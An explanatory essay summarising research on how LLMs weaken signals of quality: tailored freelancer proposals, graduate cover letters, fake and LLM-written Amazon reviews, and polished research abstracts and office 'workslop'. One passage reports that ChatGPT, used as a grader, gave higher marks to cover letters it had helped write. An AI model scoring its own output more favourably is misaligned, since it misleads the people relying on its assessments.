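In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied what happened when the tool arrived, using 5.8 million proposals for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how much a proposal's wording overlapped with the job post's, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. This is cruder than asking an LLM, but polish alone doesn't raise the score. One human-written proposal that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.34 out of 1 because it discussed the scrolling feature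 the employer wanted, while a fluent but generic one scored 0.001.

Only some workers had the tool, so Cui and colleagues could estimate its effect using difference-in-differences. They measured how much tailoring changed among workers with access and subtracted the change among workers without it. The result is the tool's effect, provided tailoring would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups. The main threat to this assumption was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the tool arrived. Cui and colleagues assumed that GPT-4's effects on the two groups had settled by then.

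Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Workers whose earlier proposals were generic gained the most. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback by about 5%, but this result disappears under modest changes to the assumptions.

The tool can help a worker even as proposals become less useful to employers. Before the launch, more tailored proposals were clearly more likely to lead to callbacks. Afterwards this link was 52% weaker, and the link with job offers disappeared. These figures compare all employers before and after the launch, because every employer now received proposals from the tool, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Some of the weakening could therefore be due to GPT-4 or other changes, although it appeared in the first month after the launch.

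Tailoring also became less useful to workers who wrote their own proposals. Its link with callbacks weakened by 70% for proposals from the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers may have recognised some of the tool's output, but they also seem to have discounted tailoring in general. Some of the other proposals may have come from ChatGPT, but this can't be checked from the data.

The link fell by 51% among employers who had hired in these categories shortly before the launch, compared with 28.5% among those who had not. The experienced employers had given tailoring more weight before the launch, and afterwards the two groups gave it about the same weight. Few employers hire often enough on the site to learn from a string of bad hires. Cui and colleagues suggest that employers who knew the old applicant pool noticed the change more easily.

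Employers turned to workers' records instead. The link between reputation and callbacks grew 22% stronger, but the link with final offers hardly changed, so the shift mainly affected whom employers talked to.

A little human effort may still have helped. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the tool's proposals within a minute of clicking the button. The average chance of an offer was only 0.44%, but it was 0.29 percentage points higher when workers spent about three minutes longer on a proposal than they usually did. Editing may have added something that employers valued, or workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

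### How both studies can be right

Cui and colleagues found no visible change in how often employers hired, how much they paid or how often workers completed the job. The study that simulated a fall in the quality of hires measured different things, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Simulation without proposals (Galdin and Silbert) | Observed after the launch (Cui and colleagues) |
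|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | Down 1.5% | No visible change |
| Average winning bid | Down 5% | No visible change |
| Share of jobs completed | Not simulated | No visible change |
| Hiring of the top fifth by ability | Down 19% | Not measured |
| Hiring of the bottom fifth by ability | Up 14% | Not measured |

Suppose employers fill 100 jobs before ChatGPT's release and 100 after it, and the most able fifth of workers get 30 of the first hundred and 24 of the second. Total hiring is unchanged, but the most able workers get a fifth fewer jobs. The simulation predicts only a tiny fall in hiring, which would be hard to see in a weekly chart. Galdin and Silbert's real data also show little overall change. After the release, the hiring rate was 97% of its earlier level and the completion rate was 99%.

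A weaker worker may finish a job but do it less well, so completion is a weak measure of quality. Reputation may also have made up for part of the loss, since it predicted five-star completion in Galdin and Silbert's data both before and after ChatGPT. They found that reputation and other visible facts explain only 3% of ability, but this refers to the kind of ability that proposals revealed, and a good record may reflect other strengths. Timing could also matter, since Cui and colleagues followed the market for only five months after ChatGPT's launch, while Galdin and Silbert's later comparison starts almost a year after it.

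To find out who is getting the jobs, researchers would need a measure of ability that doesn't depend on the proposals, such as a coding test that workers took before ChatGPT existed. If the top fifth on the test won the same share of similar jobs in 2024 as in 2022, employers had found a good substitute for the proposals. If their share had fallen by about 19%, the simulation would look right.

Experts would also need to grade the finished work without knowing who did it or when. LLMs may have made weak programmers better at the job as well as at applying for it, in which case hiring more of them would be less of a mistake. A platform could learn more by giving the tool to all applicants for some randomly chosen jobs and to no applicants for others. It could then compare the quality of the work employers received.

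### The cost to newcomers

A reputation takes longer to fake than a cover letter, although sellers of fake reviews have shown that it can be done. Its main drawback is that newcomers have none. The share of workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample who applied without ever having won a job on the site rose from 71% before ChatGPT to 84% afterwards. The model's estimates imply that employers would pay roughly $87 more for a worker with a high reputation than for an equally able newcomer.

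A newcomer whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored than a rival's used to make up about $26 of that gap. By 2024 that had fallen to $15, and the rival could produce the same proposal more easily. Offering a very low price didn't set an able newcomer apart, because a weak one could do the same.

When employers rely on records, new workers can't get the jobs they need to build one. Employers have little reason to hire them, because an employer who tries a newcomer takes all the risk of a bad result, while most of the benefit of discovering a good worker goes to later employers. Each employer may be right to choose a worker with a long record, even if the market as a whole would do better if employers tried more newcomers.

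Neither study has shown that newcomers win fewer jobs as a result. Cui and colleagues say this could happen because employers gave more weight to reputation, but they found that shift only in callbacks. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, hiring changes much more between workers of different ability than between groups with different visible characteristics. The most likely losers are therefore able newcomers who would have stood out, rather than newcomers in general.

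### Cover letters for first jobs

Graduates applying for a first permanent job are all newcomers in this sense, and they usually write longer letters. In the first of two experiments in *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to apply for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The students had an hour to write a letter. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT and received brief training in prompting it, while the others could not use any LLM. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each application without knowing about the two groups.

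The letters from the ChatGPT group scored about 0.22 standard deviations higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Weaker letters gained the most. The improvement was clearest in the opening and closing paragraphs, which mattered less to the recruiters than the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing. Most students who used ChatGPT asked it for help with the motivation part of the letter, but that part didn't clearly improve. ChatGPT removed more than a third of the language errors but introduced longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

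The recruiters were no more likely to give the students with ChatGPT a high chance of an interview, but the sample was too small to rule out a real benefit. These students also used GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024, and a current model might do better with the parts recruiters care about.

For the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues recruited 401 people who work in human resources through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each graded five letters from the first experiment. The researchers told one group nothing about ChatGPT, told a second that it had helped with some of the letters, and told a third exactly which ones. People in the second group also had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped with, and they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

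Recruiters who knew which letters were AI-assisted rated the best letters that students had written unaided about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than recruiters did who knew only that some letters were AI-assisted. They were also more willing to invite the students who wrote them to an interview, and they did not mark down the AI-assisted letters. This suggests that a good letter still impresses recruiters when they know the applicant wrote it unaided.

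But the evidence for this is weak. The extra credit, measured against recruiters who had heard nothing about ChatGPT, was small and within the margin of error. The comparison also used only four top-rated letters, two unaided and two AI-assisted, and no real applicant's job depended on the grades.

About half of the recruiters favoured making applicants disclose their use of LLMs. But if recruiters give extra credit to letters written without an LLM, applicants have a reason to lie, and recruiters cannot tell by reading a letter whether an LLM was used. A detector might catch careless applicants, though as with coursework, a program that rewords the text can defeat it.

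Abbas Nejad and colleagues also modelled the effect of LLMs improving weak cover letters more than strong ones. In their model, the best workers should go to the best firms, but LLMs cause mismatches that reduce total output by up to 0.8%. The loss is largest when about 80% of applicants use LLMs. It disappears when everyone does, because recruiters can then allow for the inflation, as long as better applicants still write better letters. On Freelancer.com, however, tailored proposals no longer came from the workers who would do the job better, so employers could not identify those workers by allowing for the inflation.

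### Other ways to choose

Research at NHH, a Norwegian business school, suggests that many employers outside the freelance market also no longer trust cover letters when choosing candidates (Kragh, 2026, *The cover letter is obsolete in job applications*). Yet in the Netherlands, 80% of companies still used letters to screen applicants in 2024 (Wicker, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2026, *AI maakt solliciteren makkelijker, maar matching moeilijker*).

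Wicker and colleagues expect companies to rely more on interviews and tests, which take more staff time, though LLMs may save some of it. They describe a comparison of more than 70,000 applicants in which those interviewed by an AI voice agent were more likely to get an offer and start the job than those interviewed by a person. People made the hiring decisions in both cases. Using an LLM to grade the letters is riskier. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher marks to the ones it had helped to write, even though the human recruiters had not found those any more worthy of an interview.

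In Tuck's article, Galdin suggests that an employer could hire a freelancer for the first 10% of a job before deciding on the rest. If three workers each did the first tenth of a $110 job, the trials would cost $33, of which the employer would have spent $11 anyway. The employer would also have to judge three pieces of work, and some jobs are hard to divide. But newcomers could compete without a track record, and if a worker used an LLM to do the trial well, the employer would still learn what to expect from the rest of the job.

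## Product ratings on Amazon

When proposals stopped being useful, employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. Online shoppers have long relied on similar evidence in star ratings, which average earlier buyers' opinions of a product.

Averaging many reviews reduces the effect of luck. Suppose 70% of a kettle's buyers give it five stars and the other 30% give it one, so that its true score is 3.8. The average will typically miss that score by about 0.6 stars with 10 reviews and about 0.2 with 100.

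Averaging many reviews doesn't help against bought ones, because they all push the rating the same way. Suppose the worse of two kettles pleases only 60% of its buyers and has a rating of 3.4 after 100 honest reviews. If the seller buys 50 five-star reviews, its rating rises to 3.9 and overtakes that of the better one. A higher rating persuades more shoppers, and it probably also moves the product up Amazon's search results, where more people see it.

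### Reviews bought on Facebook

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) draws on direct observation of sellers buying fake reviews, whereas most earlier researchers had to guess which reviews were fake. Research assistants joined private Facebook groups where sellers offered to compensate people who bought a product and praised it. Over nine months they found about 1,500 such products, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings, and tracked their ratings, prices and sales ranks on Amazon.

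The same economists summarise the results in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. Once a seller started recruiting, new reviews per week nearly doubled, and their average rating rose from 4.3 stars to 4.5. The rise began to fade after about two weeks. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

The reviews may not have caused all of that growth, because many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time. In March 2020, Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during this purge got little for their money, but otherwise behaved much like sellers who recruited at other times. By comparing the two groups, He and colleagues estimated that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

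Some economists had suggested that fake reviews might be fairly harmless. A good new product starts with no reviews, so few people buy it and review it. Able newcomers on Freelancer.com have a similar problem. A few bought reviews could get the product noticed, and satisfied customers would then keep its rating high. On this view, buying reviews is a form of advertising, used mostly by sellers who expect customers to like their products.

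The change in reviews and sales after sellers stopped buying reviews is evidence against this. Within eight weeks, the average new rating fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1, the share of one-star reviews rose sharply, and sales declined. The share of one-star reviews rose most for young products, the ones fake reviews were supposed to help.

Part of that jump occurs simply because the bought reviews stop diluting the one-star reviews. If a product gets 10 real reviews a week, one of them with one star, and 10 bought ones, its share of one-star reviews is 5%. When the buying stops, the share doubles to 10%, even if real customers are as happy as before. The fall to 4.1 is harder to explain this way, because these products averaged 4.3 before the recruiting began. If they were good products, their ratings should have stayed at or above that level.

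In a draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) made a more direct comparison using largely the same data. They removed the reviews that were probably fake and estimated what share of real customers had a five-star experience. The average was 41% for products whose sellers bought reviews and 64% for products whose sellers didn't.

Paying for reviews can be a sign of quality if the payment doesn't depend on what the reviewer writes. The Chinese marketplace Taobao has such a scheme, and the draft cites research showing that better sellers were more likely to use it. This fits Spence's logic, because an honest review is worth more to a seller with a good product. Paying only for five-star reviews doesn't signal quality, because the seller gets the same praise however bad the product is.

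### Misinformation and mistrust

Gandhi and colleagues distinguish two effects of fake reviews. Misinformation leads shoppers who believe the fakes to overrate bad products. Mistrust leads shoppers who know some reviews are fake but can't tell which to discount honest ratings too.

Suppose a rating means that a product pleases 80% of its buyers if the reviews are honest, but only 50% if the seller bought some of them. A shopper who thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller did so should expect

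0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 80% = 68%

An honest product then gets too little credit, while a dishonest one still gets too much.

Gandhi and colleagues showed 401 people Amazon product pages and asked how likely it was that the seller of each product had bought reviews. The average answer was 42% for products with bought reviews and 39% for products without them. In a smaller follow-up survey that also let people read some of the reviews, the averages were 35.2% and 34.8%. People were more suspicious of high ratings but paid little attention to the number of reviews, which is a better guide according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*.

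The exact percentages are less reliable because the survey's payment rule rewarded exaggeration. Someone who answered *x*% earned *x* cents if the product had bought reviews and 100 − *x* cents if it hadn't. A person who believed the chance was 40% would earn 52 cents on average by saying so, but 60 cents by answering 0%. If people could tell the products apart, exaggerated answers would have widened the gap between the two averages.

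The researchers then used weekly sales to estimate how shoppers respond to prices and expected quality. With these estimates, they simulated the market with and without fake reviews, and with and without mistrust, letting sellers adjust their prices each time. The table shows the 2024 draft's results relative to a market with neither fake reviews nor mistrust. Buyers' welfare is the value they get from their purchases minus the price they pay.

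| Simulated market | Buyers' welfare | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews, but shoppers trust every rating | −0.8% | +0.7% |
| No fake reviews, but shoppers still mistrust ratings | +0.2% | −1.7% |
| Fake reviews and mistrust, as in the real market | −0.7% | −1.0% |

Misinformation causes most of the harm to buyers because it can make a bad product look better than a good one. Mistrust makes good and bad products look more alike, so shoppers who choose wrongly tend to get something only slightly worse. Sellers of good products also find it harder to charge extra for quality, and the lower prices make up for shoppers' mistakes. In the later version of the paper, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude that price competition largely offsets the harm from mistrust.

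According to UCLA Anderson Review, the later version estimates that fake reviews raise unit sales by an average of 27.2% for sellers who buy them and reduce honest sellers' sales by 4.4%. Honest sellers also have to cut their prices.

An experiment found a much larger loss to buyers. In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) had 10,000 people in the United Kingdom shop on a site that resembled Amazon. Each chose between five products at the same price: one good, one bad and three average. Some participants saw fake positive reviews of the bad product, which made them more likely to choose a worse product. The estimated loss was about 12 cents per dollar spent, compared with at most about 1% of a typical purchase price in the Amazon simulations.

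The experiment showed everyone in the affected groups a bad product with fake reviews, and its prices were fixed. On Amazon, many searches turn up alternatives without fake reviews, and those get cheaper when competing sellers use them. The 12 cents is therefore closer to the loss when a shopper encounters a product with fake reviews than to the average loss across all shopping on Amazon. Teaching participants about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%, so some extra mistrust helped them.

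### Amazon's incentive to remove fakes

Amazon takes a percentage of each sale, so it earns more when shoppers overrate products and less when they underrate them. In the simulations, removing every fake review without shoppers noticing would reduce its revenue by about 0.8%, because the inflated sales would disappear but shoppers would still mistrust reviews. If shoppers also regained their trust, revenue would rise by about 1%.

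The gain therefore comes from restoring trust, which Amazon can try to do without removing many fake reviews. Its revenue is highest when fake reviews are common and everyone believes them. The most profitable policy in the short run is to advertise strict enforcement and remove just enough fakes to make the claim believable.

Gandhi and colleagues doubt that shoppers would stay fully trusting for long, since many would notice that highly rated products kept disappointing them. Their estimates also leave out the customers Amazon might lose over several years. According to the draft's text, fake reviews slightly increase Amazon's revenue overall, but the draft's simulated figures show a loss, as does the 2025 version. Amazon does remove fake reviews, as the 2020 purge shows, but it gains little financially from removing them thoroughly, and shoppers can't easily check how well it does so.

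### Reviews written by LLMs

LLMs can now write the text of a fake review. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell such reviews from real ones. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and generated another 25 with OpenAI's o1 model, asking it for slang, uneven lengths and the occasional typo. When 288 British adults judged all 50, they were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

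These judges accepted 65.8% of the real reviews and 64.2% of the machine-written ones as real. The ratio is about 1.02, so a reader's verdict that a review is real is almost no evidence that it is. The judges were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 67%, and the more confident ones were no more accurate.

People were suspicious of enthusiastic reviews, so they caught more of the fake positive reviews but also rejected more of the real ones. They were more likely to believe fake negative reviews. A seller could use these against a competitor, but Gandhi and colleagues found this much less profitable than buying positive reviews. The seller would have to pay full price for the competitor's product, and many of the customers driven away would buy from other competitors.

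Meng and colleagues gave the same task to seven leading LLMs from early 2025, and their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Most labelled nearly every review real, and together they caught only 9% of the fakes. Grok-3 scored 50% by labelling all 50 reviews real, because half of them were, and o1 detected almost none of the reviews it had generated. Newer models may do better, but real Amazon reviews averaged only about 30 words in a random sample, and even commercial detectors are less accurate on texts that short.

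Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may use an LLM to tidy up a complaint and a paid reviewer may write without one. People already wrote convincing fake reviews before LLMs. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, Hollenbeck points out that paid reviewers have a strong financial reason to write reviews that pass Amazon's filter.

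LLMs may also spread fake reviews further by summarising them. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that AI-written summaries lean towards the opinions in fake reviews. If so, paid-for praise can reach shoppers who never read a full review.

### The cost of a verified purchase

Amazon labels a review a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product on the site, and this is much harder to fake cheaply than the text. In the Facebook groups, the reviewer buys the product and posts five stars, and the seller then refunds the price, tax and fees through PayPal. Some sellers add $5 to $10. Amazon keeps its commission of about 15%, and the seller has given away a product. Gandhi and colleagues put the total cost, before any extra payment, at roughly

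cost of making the product + 25% of its price

For a $24 product that costs $8 to make, a fake review costs about $14, or $700 for 50 reviews. An LLM saves the reviewer a few minutes of writing but doesn't reduce the $14. On a site where anyone can post a review without buying anything, writing was a much larger part of the effort, and LLMs remove most of it. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are now open to industrial-scale fraud.

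Verification limits how many fake reviews a seller can afford, but it doesn't meet Spence's condition, because a fake review costs the seller of a bad product no more than the seller of a good one. The gain may also be larger for bad products. In the draft's simulations, most products that had bought reviews would recover the cost of their first fake review within a few quarters. Only about half of the products that hadn't bought any would recover that cost after two years, because they already tended to have more and better reviews.

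Reviewers' histories can also help identify products with fake reviews. People who sell one review often sell several, so products whose sellers buy reviews tend to share unusually many reviewers. A program that used this overlap, along with features of the text, photos and products, classified about 86% of products correctly. To avoid detection, a seller would need reviewers with ordinary purchase histories, which an LLM can't produce by writing better text.

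### Estimates of how many reviews are fake

Nobody can directly count the fake reviews on a large site, and published estimates measure different things. Many industry estimates come from websites, such as Fakespot and ReviewMeta, that grade reviews by looking for suspicious patterns. ReviewMeta supplied data for The Hustle's *5-star phonies*. These sites usually can't see whether anyone was paid, and one that sells its detection services has an incentive to find many fakes.

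Even a fairly accurate program can overcount fake reviews. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reviews are fake, and the program catches 80 of them but wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest ones. It flags 170 reviews, or 17%, when only 10% are fake.

A 2023 British government study, which Meng and colleagues cite, estimated that at least one in ten reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. It counted a review as fake if it was misleading and didn't reflect a real experience, whoever or whatever wrote it.

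Gandhi and colleagues give a much higher figure of 47%, but this is the average share of five-star reviews that were fake among products whose sellers had already been caught buying reviews. They counted a reviewer as fake if that person had given five stars to several products whose sellers seemed to buy reviews. This method misses people who sold only one review, and it wrongly counts any honest reviews by the people it flags. Among products whose sellers did not buy reviews, flagged reviewers wrote only 0.6% of reviews.

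### The US rule on fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, introduced a rule to deter fake reviews, which took effect on 21 October 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it bans writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience or existence, including AI-generated ones. It also covers star ratings without text, reviews by employees who don't disclose their connection to the business, and threats against people who post bad reviews. A business may still reward customers for reviewing a product, but not on condition that the review is positive or negative.

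The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a fake review brings a seller $20 in profit, about a 1 in 2,650 chance of paying that penalty would cancel the gain. Unlike the price of a verified purchase, the penalty falls only on sellers who cheat. But it will deter them only if they think the FTC can catch them and collect the money.

The FTC began enforcing the rule on 22 December 2025, fourteen months after it took effect, by sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies. According to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), the conduct in question included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family, and using reviews from people who had never tried the product. The companies had five business days to confirm a compliance plan. On the same day, the FTC dropped an earlier order against an AI company because it had decided the company wasn't responsible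 for any fake reviews. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) describes both actions.

Two larger cases followed in late 2026. In October, a federal court temporarily shut down Digital Forensics, which charged victims of online sexual blackmail thousands of dollars for help. The FTC accused the company of failing to provide that help and of deceptive review practices, according to *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026).

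In November, the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations about its reviews, delivery times and the origin of its cotton, without admitting liability. The order also bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews, according to *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Neither report mentions the new rule, and both cases involve much more than reviews, so other sellers can learn little from them about what fake reviews alone would cost.

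## Polished writing in research papers and office reports

A shopper who buys a bad kettle because of fake reviews finds out within days, but someone who relies on a research paper or a market report may never learn whether the work behind it was sound. Checking that work can take as long as redoing it, so readers look for signs of care in the writing.

The business professor Ethan Mollick described this habit in a passage posted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2024). In many organisations, people's measurable output is words. Readers take the number of words as a sign of effort, the quality of the writing as a sign of intelligence and the absence of errors as a sign of care. An employee with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can now produce a formal report that shows all three signs with little effort.

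In *Most intellectual labour is proof of work*, Barretto (2026) argues that most business documents matter mainly as evidence that the author has thought about the subject. Anyone can see whether a builder has taken care over a house, but judging the content of a contract bid or a progress report takes an expert. The managers who decide usually aren't experts, so they judge the document's presentation instead.

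Clear writing could be a sign of good thinking only if it was easier for people who had done the thinking, which is plausible. An analyst who understands why sales fell can explain it in an afternoon, while one who doesn't must work it out first or avoid the parts they don't understand. Either analyst can now get a fluent explanation from an LLM in a minute, just as strong and weak applicants can get equally tailored letters.

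### Polish before LLMs

The main objection is that polish was always a poor guide to quality, partly because people could buy it. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which economists rated working papers more highly after language editing and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. Editing can also make a paper's contribution easier to see, as Bichler and Gopal point out, so the higher ratings weren't necessarily a mistake. But authors who could afford an editor had an advantage unrelated to their research.

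A lot of polished human work was also empty. A team could spend a week perfecting a strategy document that nobody needed, and the result would show effort but not thought. Barretto thinks the only value was ever in the thinking that writing the document required.

Even a weak sign of quality can save time for an editor with hundreds of manuscripts to sort. How much editors have lost to LLMs depends on how well polish indicated quality before and how well it does now. The best measurements come from scientific papers.

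### A reversal in research papers

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. The preprints dated from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and related fields), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (mostly social science and law).

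Authors rarely say whether they used an LLM, so the researchers inferred it from the abstracts. They took abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. Comparing the two versions showed how often each word appears in sentences by people and in sentences by the model. For each later abstract, they estimated α, the share of sentences that an LLM had modified, by finding the value that best explained the words in it. The model behind the estimate is

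probability of a sentence = (1 − α) × its probability in human text + α × its probability in LLM text

If a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of rewritten ones, each appearance raises the estimate of α. The researchers counted a preprint as LLM-assisted if α was above 0.1.

They measured the complexity of the writing by reversing the sign of the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula:

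complexity = 1.015 × words per sentence + 84.6 × syllables per word − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence scores about −34 if its words average 1.8 syllables and about −9 if they average 2.1. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so the score doesn't show whether a text is clear or correct.

The researchers judged a preprint's quality by whether it had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. This let them compare complexity with publication for more than 260,000 preprints posted since the start of 2023.

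LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average in all three repositories. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared for promotional words and syllables per word but was much weaker for sentence length, so the result is mainly about vocabulary.

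The effects are small, especially after controlling for each paper's field and posting month. Without those controls, the study's coefficients imply that on arXiv, a 25-point rise in complexity went with roughly a 2.5-percentage-point higher chance of publication for human-written papers and a 5-point lower chance for LLM-assisted ones. With them, the chance was about 1 point higher for human-written papers and 1 point lower for LLM-assisted ones. This supports part of the objection, since complexity only weakly predicted publication even for human-written papers.

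The controls matter because newer preprints have had less time to get published. If LLM-assisted abstracts became more complex over time, the most complex ones would have been published less often simply because they were newer.

Kusumegi and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, using 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2024. ICLR publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers, so they could use about 28,000 review scores instead of waiting for publication. They found the same small reversal. Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, and an extra 25 points of complexity went with a score about 0.1 higher for human-written papers and slightly less than 0.1 lower for LLM-assisted ones.

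If anyone can fake a sign of quality, it should stop predicting quality, but that doesn't explain why it would start predicting poor quality. One possible explanation for the reversal is that complexity in LLM-assisted abstracts reflects how much of the writing researchers left to the model. If those who leave nearly all of it to the model also take less care with their research, the most complex abstracts will tend to belong to the weakest papers. An editor who knew which papers were LLM-assisted could then count long words against them. An editor who didn't know couldn't tell whether long words suggested a strong paper or a weak one.

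### Problems with the evidence

The researchers could not reliably identify LLM use in individual papers. Their estimates agreed fairly well with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector (correlation 0.64). The errors probably aren't random, so they may do more than blur the difference between the two groups. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit what an LLM writes. The study counts these authors as writing without LLMs, and they may be unusually careful, so the comparison may be partly between careful and careless users of LLMs.

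Publication is also a proxy for quality. Good papers get rejected, and reviewers may dislike prose that sounds like an LLM even when the research is sound. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but they use reviewers' verdicts as the measure of quality. If the language had fooled reviewers, LLM-assisted papers with complex abstracts should have done better in review, and they did worse. This suggests that elaborate prose didn't get weak papers past people who read them closely. It may still mislead people who read only the abstract, but this evidence can't show that.

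The data also end in June 2024, before reasoning models became common. Kusumegi and colleagues say newer models could strengthen, change or reverse the effects.

### Later studies

*More Versus Better* (2026), by Gartenberg, Hasan and their co-editors at the management journal *Organization Science*, has newer data that include unpublished papers. It used the AI-text detector Pangram to score the abstracts of 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, and papers with AI-written text account for nearly all of the increase. The table covers papers submitted after the release. A desk rejection means that editors rejected a paper without sending it to reviewers.

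| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with light AI use did at least as well as those with almost none, while papers whose abstracts were mostly AI-written did much worse. This fits the idea that the amount of writing an author leaves to AI is related to the paper's quality.

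Gartenberg and colleagues used the same Flesch formula but treated easy reading as the mark of good writing, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues had treated complexity as the traditional sign of merit. At Organization Science, papers with easier abstracts were slightly less likely to be desk-rejected. Even among papers with almost no AI text, those that made it through the editorial process were slightly easier to read than average. So the preference for complex abstracts in human-written preprints may not hold in every field. Both studies found that LLM-assisted abstracts were harder to read, but the AI-written ones at Organization Science also used fewer passives, hedged less and were more specific.

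AI-written papers may do worse more because of who uses LLMs than because of what LLMs do to a paper. The appendix to *More Versus Better* looks at first authors who submitted at least two papers. Across different authors, papers with fully AI-written abstracts were 25 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than papers with fully human ones. Between papers by the same author, the difference was about 5 points, with a margin of error from roughly 6 points lower to 17 points higher. Still, the same author's abstracts were about one standard deviation harder to read when an LLM wrote them.

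The evidence on LLM use is more favourable for grant proposals. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential proposals from two large American universities to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), comparing proposals by the same researcher from 2023 to 2025. At the NIH, high LLM use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than low use. There was no detectable difference at the NSF.

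The proposals with more LLM use were also more similar to projects the same agency had recently funded. Qian and colleagues tested whether wording alone explained this by having an LLM rewrite older abstracts. The rewriting hardly changed how distinctive the abstracts were, so the ideas themselves seem to have become more conventional. Among funded NIH projects, more LLM use was associated with about 5% more publications, but not with clearly more highly cited ones.

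In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared citations of published health informatics papers from a collection of 69,209. LLM-assisted papers were not consistently cited more or less than the others over equal periods after publication. But all of these papers had passed peer review, so the comparison leaves out most of the weak manuscripts that editors complain about.

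None of these later studies repeats the test that produced the reversal, which compared complexity with acceptance separately for human-written and LLM-assisted papers. They do suggest that heavy LLM use can be a sign of a weak paper in one setting and be associated with success in another.

LLMs may also make abstracts read more alike, which gives editors less information for judging them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes experiments by Sourati and colleagues in which LLM rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21% to 50%. But on arXiv this variance had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release, so LLMs can't be the only cause of the decline there.

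### Workslop

Office reports don't usually go through peer review, so the first person to find that one is empty may be the colleague who has to use it. In September 2025, researchers from the company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab named such work "workslop". They defined it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward (Harvard Business Review, quoted in Willison, 2025). The sender saves effort, but the recipient has to interpret, correct or redo the work.

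BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online. Of these, 40% had received workslop in the previous month, and 53% admitted to sending it at least some of the time. Respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, and said each incident took an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to deal with. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of the workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% came from people who reported to the recipient, and 16% came from managers.

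Using the workers' own estimates of their time and salaries, the researchers put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, 40% of them affected, that is

10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 ≈ $8.9 million a year

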